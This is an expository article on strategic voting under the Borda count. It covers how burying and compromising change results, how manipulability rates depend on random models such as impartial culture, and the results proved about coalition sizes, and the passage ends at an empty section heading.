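# Strategic voting under the Borda count: how it works and how often it can succeed

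## The Borda count and what a manipulability rate measures

The Borda count is a rule for choosing one winner from ballots that rank the candidates. Each place on a ballot is worth a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer who proposed it in 1770, though Nicholas of Cusa had described it more than three centuries earlier. Slovenia uses it to fill two minority seats in its National Assembly, Nauru elects its parliament by a variant, and many private organisations and competitions use some form of it. The rule has been known as easy to manipulate for almost as long as it has existed, and Borda replied that he had meant it for honest people.

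With m candidates, first place is worth m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place. Some authors count from m down to 1 instead. That gives every candidate one extra point per ballot, so the winner stays the same as long as every voter ranks every candidate.

A second way of computing the score explains much of how the rule behaves. A candidate in place k on a ballot has m − k candidates below, and receives m − k points. Each point therefore records one voter ranking that candidate above one rival. Write W(x, y) for the number of voters who rank x above y. The Borda score of x is then the sum of x's head-to-head totals:

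B(x) = sum of W(x, y) over all rivals y

Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, works through an example with 100 voters and four names from the US presidential election of 2000. The ballots are these:

- 49 voters rank Gore, Bush, Nader, Buchanan
- 48 voters rank Bush, Buchanan, Gore, Nader
- 2 voters rank Nader, Gore, Bush, Buchanan
- 1 voter ranks Buchanan, Bush, Gore, Nader

Each row below gives the number of voters who rank the row's candidate above each of the others, and the row's sum is that candidate's Borda score.

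| | above Bush | above Gore | above Buchanan | above Nader | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bush | – | 49 | 99 | 98 | 246 |
| Gore | 51 | – | 51 | 98 | 200 |
| Buchanan | 1 | 49 | – | 49 | 99 |
| Nader | 2 | 2 | 51 | – | 55 |

Bush wins by 46 points, although 51 of the 100 voters prefer Gore to Bush. Gore beats all three rivals head to head, which makes him the Condorcet winner. He loses because his own supporters mostly put Bush second, while Bush's supporters put Gore third, behind Buchanan. So where a voter ranks Buchanan affects the contest between Bush and Gore, even though Buchanan has no chance of winning, and strategic voters exploit this effect.

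### Why the useful question is "how often?"

Under every practical voting rule, a voter can sometimes gain by voting insincerely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) proved this independently. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, lets voters submit whatever ranking they like, and allows at least three candidates to win. Every such rule either has a dictator, a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or has at least one profile (the full list of all voters' rankings in one election) in which some voter gets a result they prefer by submitting an insincere ballot.

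The theorem holds only under certain conditions. In a majority vote between two candidates, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking. If all their preferences instead follow a single left–right line, a rule that elects the median voter's favourite is safe from strategic voting. A rule can also be safe if it uses chance, for example by drawing a single ballot at random and electing its first choice. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, point out that this lottery is entirely immune to strategy but does very badly at electing the candidate who would give voters the most total satisfaction.

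With a way to break ties, the Borda count meets all the theorem's conditions, so it is manipulable in the theorem's sense, as is every other serious rule for three or more candidates. But a single profile where manipulation works is enough to make a rule manipulable, so the theorem classes a rule that can be manipulated in one profile out of a billion with one that can be manipulated in almost all of them. Green-Armytage and colleagues give this as the reason to measure vulnerability numerically, and most research on strategic voting under Borda starts from the same idea.

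### Individual manipulation, coalitional manipulation and the rate

The sincere winner is the candidate elected when everyone votes sincerely. Individual manipulation is possible in a profile if one voter can get a result they prefer by changing their ballot while all others vote sincerely. Coalitional manipulation is possible if a group of voters who all prefer another candidate to the sincere winner can elect that candidate by changing their ballots while the rest vote sincerely.

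The hundred-ballot profile above is immune to individual manipulation but open to coalitional manipulation. No single Gore supporter can change the winner, because moving Bush from second place to last takes only 2 points off his lead of 46. If 24 of them do it together, Bush drops by 48 points to 198, and Gore wins with 200. Ranking a strong rival lower than one truly does is called burying. Its counterpart, compromising, means ranking a candidate higher than one truly does so that this candidate wins.

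For a set of recorded elections, the manipulability rate of a rule is the share of profiles in which manipulation is possible. For a random model, it is the probability that a randomly drawn profile is manipulable. Since a single voter counts as a group of one, the coalitional rate is never lower than the individual rate for the same profiles. Some papers instead publish the share of elections that cannot be manipulated, under a name such as "resistance to strategy".

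Suppose Borda's coalitional manipulability rate is 80% in some collection of elections. Then in 80 of every 100, some group of voters could have elected someone they all liked better, had they known what to do and acted together. The rate doesn't measure how often real voters could work out the right ballots, how often they try, or how much damage they do when they succeed. Each of these needs its own evidence. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) suggests an interpretation of the rate that applies even if nobody manipulates. After a sincere election in a manipulable profile, some voters can see from the published ballots that they could have elected someone they preferred by voting insincerely, and their regret may reduce trust in the result.

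### The choices behind every published rate

Two papers can report very different rates for the Borda count without either being wrong, because each rate rests on several decisions.

A manipulability rate can count manipulation by single voters or by groups. In a large election one ballot almost never decides the outcome, so individual manipulation is rare under nearly any rule. Most recent work therefore counts manipulation by coalitions. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, defends this choice but concedes that thousands of strangers have trouble coordinating and cannot bind one another to a plan. The standard definition also puts no limit on the size of the coalition, so a profile counts as manipulable whether changing the result takes two dozen voters or half the electorate.

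Stricter definitions of manipulability limit how the manipulators can vote. Durand also uses "unison" manipulation, in which all the manipulators must cast the same ballot. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) separately tests one crude strategy, in which everyone who prefers the challenger to the sincere winner ranks the challenger first and the sincere winner last. That strategy can be explained in one sentence, whereas the best strategy under Borda may require members of the group to rank the remaining candidates in different orders.

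Nearly all of these studies assume that manipulators see every other ballot before they fill in their own. Grossi calls this unrealistic in general, though reasonable for a small committee or where good opinion polls exist. He also offers a more cautious justification, that nobody can say in advance how well informed a manipulator will be, so one may as well plan for the worst. On that reading, the rate is an upper bound on how often voters would actually notice an opportunity to manipulate.

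The definitions also assume that the other voters keep voting sincerely, even when they could foresee the manipulation and have good reason to counter it. Grossi describes how, without this assumption, one voter adapts to another's expected manipulation, the second reconsiders in turn, and so on. A rate computed under this assumption ignores such responses, so it may count an election as vulnerable even if the other side could easily have blocked the manipulation.

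Green-Armytage and colleagues list several alternatives to the plain manipulability rate. One could weight each opportunity for manipulation by the size of the coalition it needs, the risk that it backfires, how easily other voters can block it, or the loss of welfare it might cause. One could also assume that only voters with a strong enough preference bother to strategise. They use the plain rate because it is transparent and needs no parameters beyond those of the model that generates the profiles. That is a fair reason, but the most commonly published number therefore leaves out most of what an election official would want to know.

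A manipulability rate also depends on the number of candidates and voters. Strategic voting can't help when there are only two candidates, so studies need at least three, and many stop there because the mathematics and computing get much harder with more. To study larger fields, Green-Armytage wrote a separate algorithm for each voting rule, since five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways and trying every combination of ballots is infeasible even for a modest electorate. Ties are common in a committee of seven, where the tie-breaking rule can decide whether a manipulation works, but they hardly matter in an electorate of a hundred thousand.

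### Where the profiles come from

The last decision is where the profiles come from, and it often has the largest effect. Some researchers use recorded ballots or opinion surveys. Others draw profiles from a random model, and most of the results on Borda come from four such models.

Under impartial culture, the simplest model, each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) reviewed election experiments published at three artificial-intelligence conferences, nearly all of them between 2010 and 2023. They call the model "highly unrealistic", but found that more than half of the papers using ranked ballots relied on it at least in part, and 16.2% used no other model. The problem is that random votes cancel out. With three candidates and a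 million voters, each candidate's share of first places will usually be within a tenth of a percentage point of one third. Green-Armytage and colleagues note that vote shares in real elections, by contrast, differ widely.

If every election is a near tie, a large coalition can almost always change the winner, and as the electorate grows, the coalitional manipulability rates of many rules climb towards 100%. Durand points out that rates measured under impartial culture then no longer distinguish those rules.

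*Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) defines impartial anonymous culture as the model in which every "voting situation", meaning a count of how many voters hold each ranking, is equally likely. With two candidates and 100 voters, a 50–50 split has a probability of about 8% under impartial culture, and a 90–10 split practically never happens. Under impartial anonymous culture, each of the 101 possible splits has the same probability, so a 90–10 split is as likely as a 50–50 split.

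That makes the model less artificial when there are few candidates. Boehmer and colleagues observe that unless there are very few, it produces elections much like those of impartial culture. As the number of candidates grows, each candidate's support comes from more separate rankings, and the random variations average out. In a large electorate, the standard deviation of a candidate's share of first places is about 18 percentage points with three candidates and under 4 with five. The model also doesn't make any candidate stronger than another in advance, or any two candidates similar.

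Spatial models do have similar candidates, because they place voters and candidates as points in an issue space of one or more dimensions, and each voter prefers nearer candidates to more distant ones. Green-Armytage draws both sets of points from the same bell-shaped distribution, while many computer scientists use a uniform distribution over a square. Neighbouring voters have related rankings, so the profiles contain the camps and centrists that one expects in politics. The models are artificial in that only position affects preferences. Every voter sees each candidate at the same point, and no candidate is more competent or better known than another. Candidates' positions are also random, whereas real politicians would choose theirs to help them win.

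Perturbed culture modifies impartial culture to favour one ranking. Each voter holds that same ranking with probability θ, and otherwise holds a ranking drawn at random from all m! possible rankings. The favoured ranking therefore has an expected share of θ + (1 − θ)/m! of voters, and every other ranking has (1 − θ)/m!. With three candidates and θ = 0.1, the favoured ranking is expected to have 25% of voters and each of the other five 15%, which gives the leading candidate 40% of first places and the others 30% each. As θ approaches zero, the model approaches impartial culture.

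Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced perturbed culture in 1967 to study how often majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so that no Condorcet winner exists. Under impartial culture, the chance of having no Condorcet winner stays above zero however many people vote. Under perturbed culture, it falls towards zero as the electorate grows, for any positive θ, which is closer to what recorded elections look like. Durand does not claim that the model is realistic and acknowledges its oddities. For instance, the leading candidate receives as many last places as the middling ones (30% each in the example just given), because only the candidate at the bottom of the favoured ranking gets extra last places. The defence of the model is that real elections usually have one candidate who is stronger than the rest, and θ represents this with a single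 number.

### The rules that studies compare with Borda

A manipulability rate of 60% or 90% is hard to judge without a comparison, so studies usually test several voting rules on the same profiles. The rules below come up most often.

| Rule | How it chooses the winner |
| --- | --- |
| Plurality | Elect the candidate with the most first places. |
| Anti-plurality (veto) | Elect the candidate with the fewest last places. |
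| Two-round runoff | Hold a head-to-head vote between the two candidates with the most first places. |
| Instant-runoff voting | Repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places. |
| Coombs | Repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the most last places. |
| Minimax | Elect the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. |
| Black's rule | Elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Borda winner. |
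| Nanson | Repeatedly eliminate every candidate whose Borda score is below average. |
| Baldwin | Repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the lowest Borda score. |
| Approval | Voters approve as many candidates as they like; elect the one with the most approvals. |
| Range | Voters grade every candidate on a fixed scale; elect the one with the highest total. |

In the elimination rules, the count starts over each round with only the remaining candidates. Many papers call instant-runoff voting "Hare", "the alternative vote" or "STV", and minimax is also called "maximin".

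The Black, Nanson and Baldwin rules all use Borda scores, but they always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists. Black's rule does so by definition, and for the other two this follows from the head-to-head formula. With n voters and m candidates, the average Borda score is n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes against each of the m − 1 rivals, so the winner's score is above average and neither rule can eliminate that candidate. In Grossi's example the average is 150. Nanson's rule eliminates Buchanan and Nader in the first round, and Gore then beats Bush by 51 to 49. Every other ranked rule in the table also elects Gore on those ballots, except anti-plurality, under which he ties with Bush because nobody ranks either of them last.

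Computing a rate for approval and range voting requires one more assumption, because a ranking does not determine a sincere ballot under either rule. Green-Armytage assumes that sincere voters approve every candidate they like better than average under approval voting, and that under range voting they give their favourite the top grade and their least favourite the bottom one. He notes that other assumptions are possible. Different assumptions would change which elections count as manipulable, so comparisons between Borda and these two rules are a little less firm than comparisons among the ranked rules.

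## How insincere ballots change a Borda result

Moving a candidate one place up or down a ballot changes that candidate's Borda score by one point, so we can calculate exactly how much a voter can achieve by casting an insincere ballot and which voters have the most to gain.

### What one ballot can do

Suppose that w is going to win and that a voter would rather have x. If the voter ranks x above w by d places, their sincere ballot already gives x d more points than w. The biggest gap any ballot can create is m − 1 points, with x first and w last. Switching to such a ballot therefore improves x's position against w by

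gain = m − 1 − d

The gain is largest for voters who rank x directly above w (d = 1), so they have the most strategic influence over the contest between the two. Their gain is 1 point with three candidates, 2 with four and 8 with ten. A voter who sincerely puts x first and w last gains nothing, because their ballot already has the maximum gap.

Compromising and burying each help x gain on w. If a voter ranks x in place j and w in place k among m candidates, raising x to the top gives x another j − 1 points, and dropping w to the bottom takes m − k points from w. A voter sometimes needs to do both. In an example from Macmillan's textbook chapter *An Introduction to Manipulability*, voter 1 ranks A > B > C > D and voter 2 ranks C > D > B > A. C wins with 4 points, against 3 each for A and B and 2 for D. Voter 1 can't elect A, because she already ranks A first and burying C only ties all four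 candidates at 3 points. But she can elect B, her second choice, by raising B and burying C. The ballot B > A > D > C gives B 4 points, C and D 3 each, and A 2. If she raised B without burying C, B and C would tie at 4.

Extra candidates raise the candidates' scores as well as the number of points a voter can take from a rival by ranking that rival last, so a larger field doesn't always make manipulation easier. It does make it easier when the two leading candidates are next to each other on most ballots. Suppose 60 voters rank A first and B second, 40 rank B first and A second, and all of them rank the other candidates lower. A leads by 20 points however many other candidates there are. With three candidates, moving A from second to last takes only one point off A, so 21 of B's supporters have to do it for B to win. With ten candidates, the same move takes off eight points, so three supporters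 are enough.

John Q (2004) argues in a blog post, *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, that strategic voting would make the rule "completely unworkable" if there were no limit on who could stand. The ten-candidate example makes this worry understandable, but A's supporters can shift the result just as much by burying B. After three B supporters have buried A, B leads by 840 to 836, and a single A supporter who buries B in reply puts A back in front. These totals assume that every voter ranks every candidate, and they would be calculated differently in elections that accept shorter ballots.

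### Burying, and what happens when both sides do it

Green-Armytage illustrates burying with an electorate that, scaled to 100 voters, looks like this:

- 49 voters rank A > B > C
- 24 voters rank B > A > C
- 3 voters rank B > C > A
- 24 voters rank C > B > A

The table gives the Borda scores for sincere ballots and for three kinds of insincere voting.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
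| Everyone votes sincerely | 122 | 127 | 51 | B |
| Six of the 49 A supporters vote A > C > B | 122 | 121 | 57 | A |
| All 49 A supporters vote A > C > B | 122 | 78 | 100 | A |
| All 49 vote A > C > B, and the 24 B > A > C voters vote B > C > A | 98 | 78 | 124 | C |

With sincere ballots, B wins, 5 points ahead of A. Each A supporter who buries B takes one point off that lead, so A wins if at least six of the 49 do so. A campaign could tell every A supporter to put B last without worrying about how many would listen, provided that the other voters stayed sincere.

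The same tactic can work under minimax on these ballots, but it takes more voters. B is the Condorcet winner and beats A by 51 to 49. Minimax elects A only if B loses to C by more than A loses to B, which requires at least 52 voters to rank C above B. Only 24 do so sincerely, so 28 A supporters have to join them, compared with six under Borda.

A three-candidate ballot is always worth 3 points in total, so every point that a burying voter takes from B goes to C. This does no harm while only one side buries. But if the 24 B > A > C voters also bury A, C gains points from both sides and wins. In the voters' true preferences, C loses to A by 73 to 27 and to B by 76 to 24, and 73 of the 100 voters like C least. But in the submitted ballots, C beats A by 51 to 49 and B by 73 to 27. C therefore appears to be the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet rule would also elect C from these ballots.

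C can win even if only some of the B > A > C voters bury A. Once all 49 A supporters bury B, it takes only 12 of these 24 voters to give C the victory, by 112 points to 110. Burying A hurts them, because they cannot make B win and they get their last choice instead of their second. They would do it only if they misjudged what A's supporters were doing or wanted to carry out a threat. If all 24 bury A, the 24 C > B > A voters could still make B win by ranking B first, which would give B 102 points, C 100 and A 98, but they have no reason to because C is their favourite.

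C can also win this way with far fewer supporters. Suppose 49 voters favour A, 49 favour B and 2 favour C, ranking C > B > A. If the two large camps bury each other's candidate, C gets 49 points from each camp and 4 from its own supporters, for a total of 102. B gets 100 and A gets 98.

Three strong candidates make the problem worse. *The DH3 "Dark Horse plus 3 rivals" pathology*, a web page that favours range voting, describes rivals A, B and C with 31%, 32% and 37% of the support, and a "dark horse", D, whom nobody takes seriously. If there are 100 voters and they all rank their favourite first, D second and the other two rivals below, D gets 200 points. A rival with s first places gets 3 points from each of those s voters and at most 1 from each of the others, for a maximum of 100 + 2s, so C, with 37 first places, gets at most 174. D therefore wins, even if every voter actually thinks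 D is the worst candidate. The same happens for any division of support in which no rival has half the first places.

This calculation is correct, but it doesn't show how often voters would behave like that. *The DH3 "Dark Horse plus 3 rivals" pathology (Executive summary)* describes the outcome as nearly as common as it could be. That follows only if almost all voters bury both rivals and nobody foresees the result. If just the 37 C supporters go back to putting D last, D falls to 126 points, while at least one of A and B has 150 or more.

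### Compromising, and why a majority favourite isn't safe

Compromising costs the voter something that burying does not, because they have to rank another candidate above one they like better. Under Borda it can still be worthwhile. Take 100 voters again:

- 51 voters rank A > B > C
- 25 voters rank B > A > C
- 24 voters rank C > B > A

A has 127 points, B has 125 and C has 48. The 24 C supporters like A least, and C has no chance. If three of them vote B > C > A, B gains 3 points and wins by 128 to 127. Three of the B > A > C voters could also make B win, by 125 to 124, by burying A below C.

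A is a majority favourite here, with 51 of the 100 first places. Under many rules that alone would make the result safe. Voters who rank A first never want to replace A, so none of them joins a coalition against A, and their ballots stay as they are. What protection this gives depends on how the rule counts those 51 ballots:

- Under plurality, A keeps 51 first places and no rival can collect more than 49.
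- Under instant-runoff voting, A has more than half of the votes in every round, so the count never eliminates A.
- Under any Condorcet rule, 51 ballots rank A above each rival, so A wins every head-to-head comparison whatever the other 49 voters do.

Under Borda, the 51 ballots that rank A first also give B 51 points, one more than B receives from the 25 voters who rank B first. The majority can't support A without also helping B, its second choice, unless it buries B.

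*Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* (Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy, 2019) gives an even simpler example with nine voters. Five rank A > B > C and four rank B > A > C, so A wins by 14 points to 13. If two of the four bury A by ranking it last, B wins by 13 to 12.

Much larger majorities can lose in the same way. Suppose 66 voters rank A > B > C and 34 rank B > A > C. A wins the sincere count by 166 to 134. If the 34 all vote B > C > A, A drops to 132 and B wins with 134, even though 66 of the 100 voters prefer A. If the split is 67 to 33, the tactic fails by one point.

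The general limit follows from the worst case for A. Suppose A has a share p of the first places, and count the points per voter. A gets at least (m − 1)p, even if all the other voters put A last. A rival gets at most m − 1 from each of A's opponents and m − 2 from each of A's supporters, which adds up to m − 1 − p. A is certain to finish ahead if

(m − 1)p > m − 1 − p, which means p > (m − 1)/m

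A favourite is therefore guaranteed to be safe only with more than two thirds of the first places when there are three candidates, more than three quarters when there are four, and more than 90% when there are ten. Below these shares, it may still be safe, depending on how the voters rank the other candidates.

Condorcet rules also protect some candidates who are not majority favourites. Durand calls a candidate a "resistant Condorcet winner" if, for every pair of rivals, more than half of the voters rank that candidate above both. Suppose a coalition wants to replace such a candidate, c, with d. Everyone who prefers c to d stays sincere. For any other rival e, more than half of the voters rank c above both d and e, and none of those voters is in the coalition. So c still beats both d and e, and every Condorcet rule still elects c. A majority favourite is always a resistant Condorcet winner.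 In the burying example B isn't, because only 27 voters rank B above both A and C, and that is why minimax was vulnerable there.

### The middle places

With three candidates, a manipulating group puts its own candidate first, the sincere winner last, and the remaining candidate in between. With four or more, the middle places are worth different numbers of points, so the group must also decide how to distribute those points among the other candidates. If it gives one of them too many, it can elect that candidate instead of its own.

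Macmillan uses an example with two voters to show that burying one rival can lift another. The voters rank A > B > C > D and B > C > A > D, which gives B 5 points, A 4, C 3 and D none. The first voter can bury B by voting A > C > D > B. That lowers B to 3 points but raises C to 4, level with A. Voting A > D > C > B instead elects A outright, with 4 points to 3 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D. The voter has to put D second because D has too few points to win even with the 2 gained from that ballot.

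Green-Armytage's computer program for testing Borda elections applies this idea to whole groups of voters. It first gives the challenger first place on every ballot in the group. Next it looks for a harmless rival, meaning one who would stay behind the challenger even with second place on all of those ballots, and puts that rival second. This pushes the other rivals down a place, which may make another of them harmless, and that one goes third. When none of the remaining rivals is harmless, the program changes the group's ballots one at a time to put all of those rivals joint last, until one becomes harmless or no ballots are left to change.

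Sometimes none of the rivals is harmless at the start. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy work through a four-candidate case that, scaled to nine voters, has these ballots:

- 2 voters rank B > A > C > D
- 2 voters rank B > A > D > C
- 1 voter ranks C > B > A > D
- 1 voter ranks C > A > D > B
- 1 voter ranks C > D > A > B
- 2 voters rank D > A > C > B

A wins with 16 points. The five voters in the first three lines prefer B to A, and if they all put B first, B gets 15 points. Each of their ballots also gives 2 points to the second choice and 1 to the third, so they have another 15 points to divide among A, C and D. The other four voters give 7 points to A, 8 to C and 9 to D.

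| The group's five ballots | A | B | C | D | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere | 16 | 14 | 13 | 11 | A |
| All vote B > C > D > A | 7 | 15 | 18 | 14 | C |
| All vote B > D > C > A | 7 | 15 | 13 | 19 | D |
| Each rival gets 5 of the 15 points | 12 | 15 | 13 | 14 | B |

If the five all cast the same ballot, the candidate they rank second gets 10 points and overtakes B. If they all vote B > C > D > A, C wins, though four of them prefer A. If they all vote B > D > C > A, D wins, though all five would rather have kept A.

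They also can't succeed by putting A last on every ballot, even if they vary the order of C and D. Their ballots give B's rivals 15 points in total. C can take at most 6 of these without catching B, and D at most 5, so at least 4 must go to A, the candidate the group wants to defeat. B wins if they spread the points evenly. Two of them vote B > A > C > D, and the other three vote B > C > D > A, B > D > A > C and B > D > C > A, which gives each rival 5 points.

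Two voters are enough to elect B, even though five following one simple instruction cannot. If the C > B > A > D voter switches to B > C > D > A and one of the B > A > C > D voters switches to B > C > A > D, B wins with 15 points, against 14 for A, 13 for C and 12 for D. This case is harder than most, since the crude ballot works in most simulated elections that can be manipulated at all. But it shows why a group may need to know the other ballots quite precisely. Finding the best set of ballots also becomes harder as the number of candidates grows.

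There is an exact condition for when the points will fit. Put the challenger first on all the group's ballots, leave the other places on those ballots empty, and add up the scores. Each rival's "room" is the number of points by which they now trail the challenger. However the group fills in a ballot, any k rivals together receive at least 0 + 1 + … + (k − 1) points from it, which is k(k − 1)/2. For a group of c voters to succeed, the k rivals with the least room must therefore have, between them,

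total room > c × k(k − 1)/2

for every k from 1 to m − 1. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy prove, for scoring rules in general, that in a very large electorate conditions of this kind are sufficient as well as necessary. In the nine-voter case the rivals have 8, 7 and 6 points of room. The smallest is above 0, the smallest two add up to 13, which is above 5, and all three add up to 21, which is above 15.

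In a small electorate, the manipulation can fail even when the condition holds, because the group can't cast fractions of a ballot. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy give an example with 21 voters, under a rule that awards 1 point for first place and 0.9 for second. If even one of the group's eight members ranks the sincere winner second, that candidate stays ahead, but if all eight rank the third candidate second, the third candidate takes the lead.

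### Why burying fails under instant-runoff voting

Under instant-runoff voting, a ballot counts for only one candidate at a time, the highest-ranked one still in the race. Suppose a voter prefers x to w and moves w from just below x to the bottom. As long as x is still in the race, the ballot counts for x or for a candidate ranked above x. The order of the candidates below x matters only after x is out, so burying w can never elect x. The same holds for plurality, which ignores everything below first place, and for the two-round runoff.

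Borda counts every place on every ballot from the start, so w's position matters even while x is doing well. Green-Armytage works out which of the two tactics can succeed under each type of rule:

| Rule | Compromising | Burying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality, two-round runoff, instant-runoff | Can work | Never works |
| Coombs, anti-plurality | Never works | Can work |
| Minimax and other Condorcet rules | Never works against a sincere Condorcet winner | Can work |
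| Borda, approval, range | Can work | Can work |

Under a Condorcet rule, a voter who prefers x to the Condorcet winner w cannot unseat w by raising x further. The voter already ranks x above w, so the change affects neither the head-to-head result between x and w nor any of w's other head-to-head results. Under Borda, raising x adds a point to x's score for every rival x passes, including rivals irrelevant to the contest between x and w.

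Instant-runoff voting is immune to burying but not to all strategic voting. In the burying example with 49 A supporters, sincere instant-runoff voting eliminates C first and then elects B by 51 to 49. If four A supporters vote C > A > B, the first round has 45 votes for A, 28 for C and 27 for B. This eliminates B, and A beats C by 69 to 31. Green-Armytage calls this tactic "push-over" because it gets a weak opponent into the final round.

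The push-over takes two fewer voters than burying does under Borda, but it elects A only if between 4 and 21 of A's supporters use it. If all 49 do, C gets 73 first places and wins immediately.

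## What has been proved about how often manipulation is possible

Under Borda with m candidates, one ballot can move the gap between two candidates by at most m − 2 points. Whether dissatisfied voters can overturn a result therefore depends on how far the winner leads and how many points those voters can move together. Most of the proved rates come from comparing these two quantities. The rates differ so much because they assume random models that produce leads of very different sizes.

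### Single voters and very small groups

Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, worked out how many voters it takes to change a result under impartial culture. They covered all positional rules, which award a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot, as Borda, plurality and anti-plurality do. For Borda in a large electorate, they proved that

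smallest sufficient group ≈ (winner's lead over the runner-up) / (m − 2)

The most useful members of a manipulating group are voters who sincerely rank the runner-up directly above the winner, and the group needs no others. In large electorates of this kind, the group does best to back the runner-up, and under Borda no third candidate prevents the runner-up from winning.

In a small electorate these simplifications can fail. Pritchard and Wilson give an example with eight voters:

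- 2 voters rank A > C > B
- 2 voters rank A > B > C
- 3 voters rank B > C > A
- 1 voter ranks C > A > B

A wins with 9 points, ahead of B with 8 and C with 7. Only the three voters in the third line prefer B to A, and they already rank B first and A last, so they can do nothing more to help B win. But they also prefer C to A, and if all three vote C > B > A, C beats A by 10 points to 9.

Under impartial culture, the candidates' scores grow in proportion to the number of voters, n, but the differences between them grow only with √n. With three candidates, the Borda winner's lead averages about 0.85√n points, or 85 points among 10,000 voters. The table gives the average size of the smallest group that can manipulate the result in an electorate of 10,000, calculated from Pritchard and Wilson's limiting formulas. The last column is for a rule that gives one point to every candidate in the top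 half of the ballot, rounding down if the number of candidates is odd.

| Candidates | Borda | Plurality | One point for each place in the top half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 85 | 49 | 49 |
| 4 | 47 | 37 | 42 |
| 5 | 35 | 30 | 37 |
| 10 | 20 | 17 | 28 |

Manipulating Borda takes a larger group than manipulating plurality, whatever the number of candidates. With three or four candidates, no positional rule is harder than Borda for a very small group to manipulate. With five or more, the top-half rule is harder than Borda for groups of every size to manipulate.

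The same formulas give the chance that one voter alone could change the result. With three candidates and n voters, it is about 0.85/√n under Borda and 1.47/√n under plurality. That is 0.8% and 1.5% with 10,000 voters, and a tenth of those figures with a million.

This agrees with a 1990 result by Saari, which Pritchard and Wilson recount. Using his own geometric model, Saari showed that Borda is the positional rule least open to individual manipulation when there are three candidates, but that this advantage does not extend to four.

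Saari's result seems to conflict with the many studies that rank Borda among the most manipulable rules. The difference comes from counting what a single voter can do. Suppose there are three candidates, A is winning, B is second, and all six rankings are about equally common. Under plurality, only the C > B > A voters, a sixth of the total, can help B by voting insincerely. They can switch their votes to B, while the other voters who prefer B to A already vote for B. Under Borda, twice as many can help, because the B > A > C voters can also bury A by ranking it last.

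Each of these Borda voters has less effect, because one point is a smaller share of the usual Borda lead of 85 than one vote is of the usual plurality lead of 49. Borda therefore does better on a measure that considers one voter at a time. If the coalition can be any size, the number of voters able to join it matters more, and Borda loses its advantage once leads are large.

Individual manipulability can also be measured in more detail. Pritchard and Wilson mention Aleskerov and Kurbanov (1998) and Smith (1999), who looked at how many voters could each manipulate alone, how much freedom they had in doing so and how much they would gain. Such measures can distinguish two rules that are manipulable in equally many profiles, for example if usually only one voter can manipulate under one rule while hundreds can each do so under the other.

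*How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) describes a series of theorems that strengthen the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by setting a general lower limit on how often a single voter can manipulate. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan proved the first for three candidates, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended it to any number, and Mossel and Racz removed the requirement that the rule treat all candidates alike. Under impartial culture, if a rule is far enough from being a dictatorship or otherwise trivially safe, the share of profiles in which one voter can gain cannot shrink faster than some fixed power of the number of voters and candidates. No such rule can therefore make individual manipulation exponentially rare in this model, though the theorems allow one rule to be much safer than another.

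### Why the rate approaches 100% under impartial culture

If all rankings are about equally common, two given candidates are on average (m + 1)/3 places apart on a ballot. A voter who prefers the runner-up to the winner can therefore improve the runner-up's position by an average of

m − 1 − (m + 1)/3 = 2(m − 2)/3 points

About half the electorate has that preference. If all of them vote strategically, they can move

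(m − 2)/3 points per voter in the electorate

With three candidates and a million voters, the coalition can make up about 333,000 points, nearly four hundred times the winner's average lead of about 850. With n voters, the lead grows in proportion to √n and the number of points the coalition can make up grows in proportion to n, so the chance that no coalition can change the result falls to zero as the electorate grows.

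Kim and Roush showed in 1996 that many rules have a limiting rate of 100% under impartial culture. Among positional rules, Pritchard and Wilson find only one exception, anti-plurality, whose coalitional rate tends to 50% with three candidates. A coalition under anti-plurality can only redistribute last places, and its members never rank their own candidate last, so they can't improve that candidate's total. If the candidate has more than an average share of last places, at least one rival must end up with fewer, however the coalition votes. With six candidates, this constraint almost never prevents manipulation.

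Limiting the size of the coalition makes the rate more informative. Durand cites a theorem that Xia published in 2023, which says that for many common rules under impartial culture, the chance that at most B manipulators can change the result among n voters is of the order of

B/√n, up to a maximum of 1

As long as the chance is small, doubling the size of the coalition roughly doubles it, and quadrupling the electorate halves it. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, ten manipulators are enough to manipulate about 8% of Borda elections and 14% of plurality elections. Both rules follow the same law, so the law alone isn't enough to determine which is safer, as Durand points out. The rules differ in the constant multiplying B/√n, which Pritchard and Wilson's formulas give for positional rules.

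The √n law depends on candidates being evenly matched. Xia proved a more general result in 2012 that covers almost all common rules and any fixed distribution from which voters draw their rankings independently. As the electorate grows, the number of changed ballots needed to reach a given goal almost always falls into one of four classes:

- none, because the goal has already been reached
- a number of the order of √n
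- a number of the order of n, meaning a fixed share of the electorate
- no number is enough

The theorem applies to bribery and to adding or deleting ballots as well as to strategic voting. It doesn't establish which class is most common, or how large an electorate must be before the classification becomes reliable. It does show that impartial culture is unusual, since a model in which one candidate is stronger puts most elections in the third or fourth class, where the manipulators need a fixed share of the voters or can't succeed at all.

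### Proofs that need no random model

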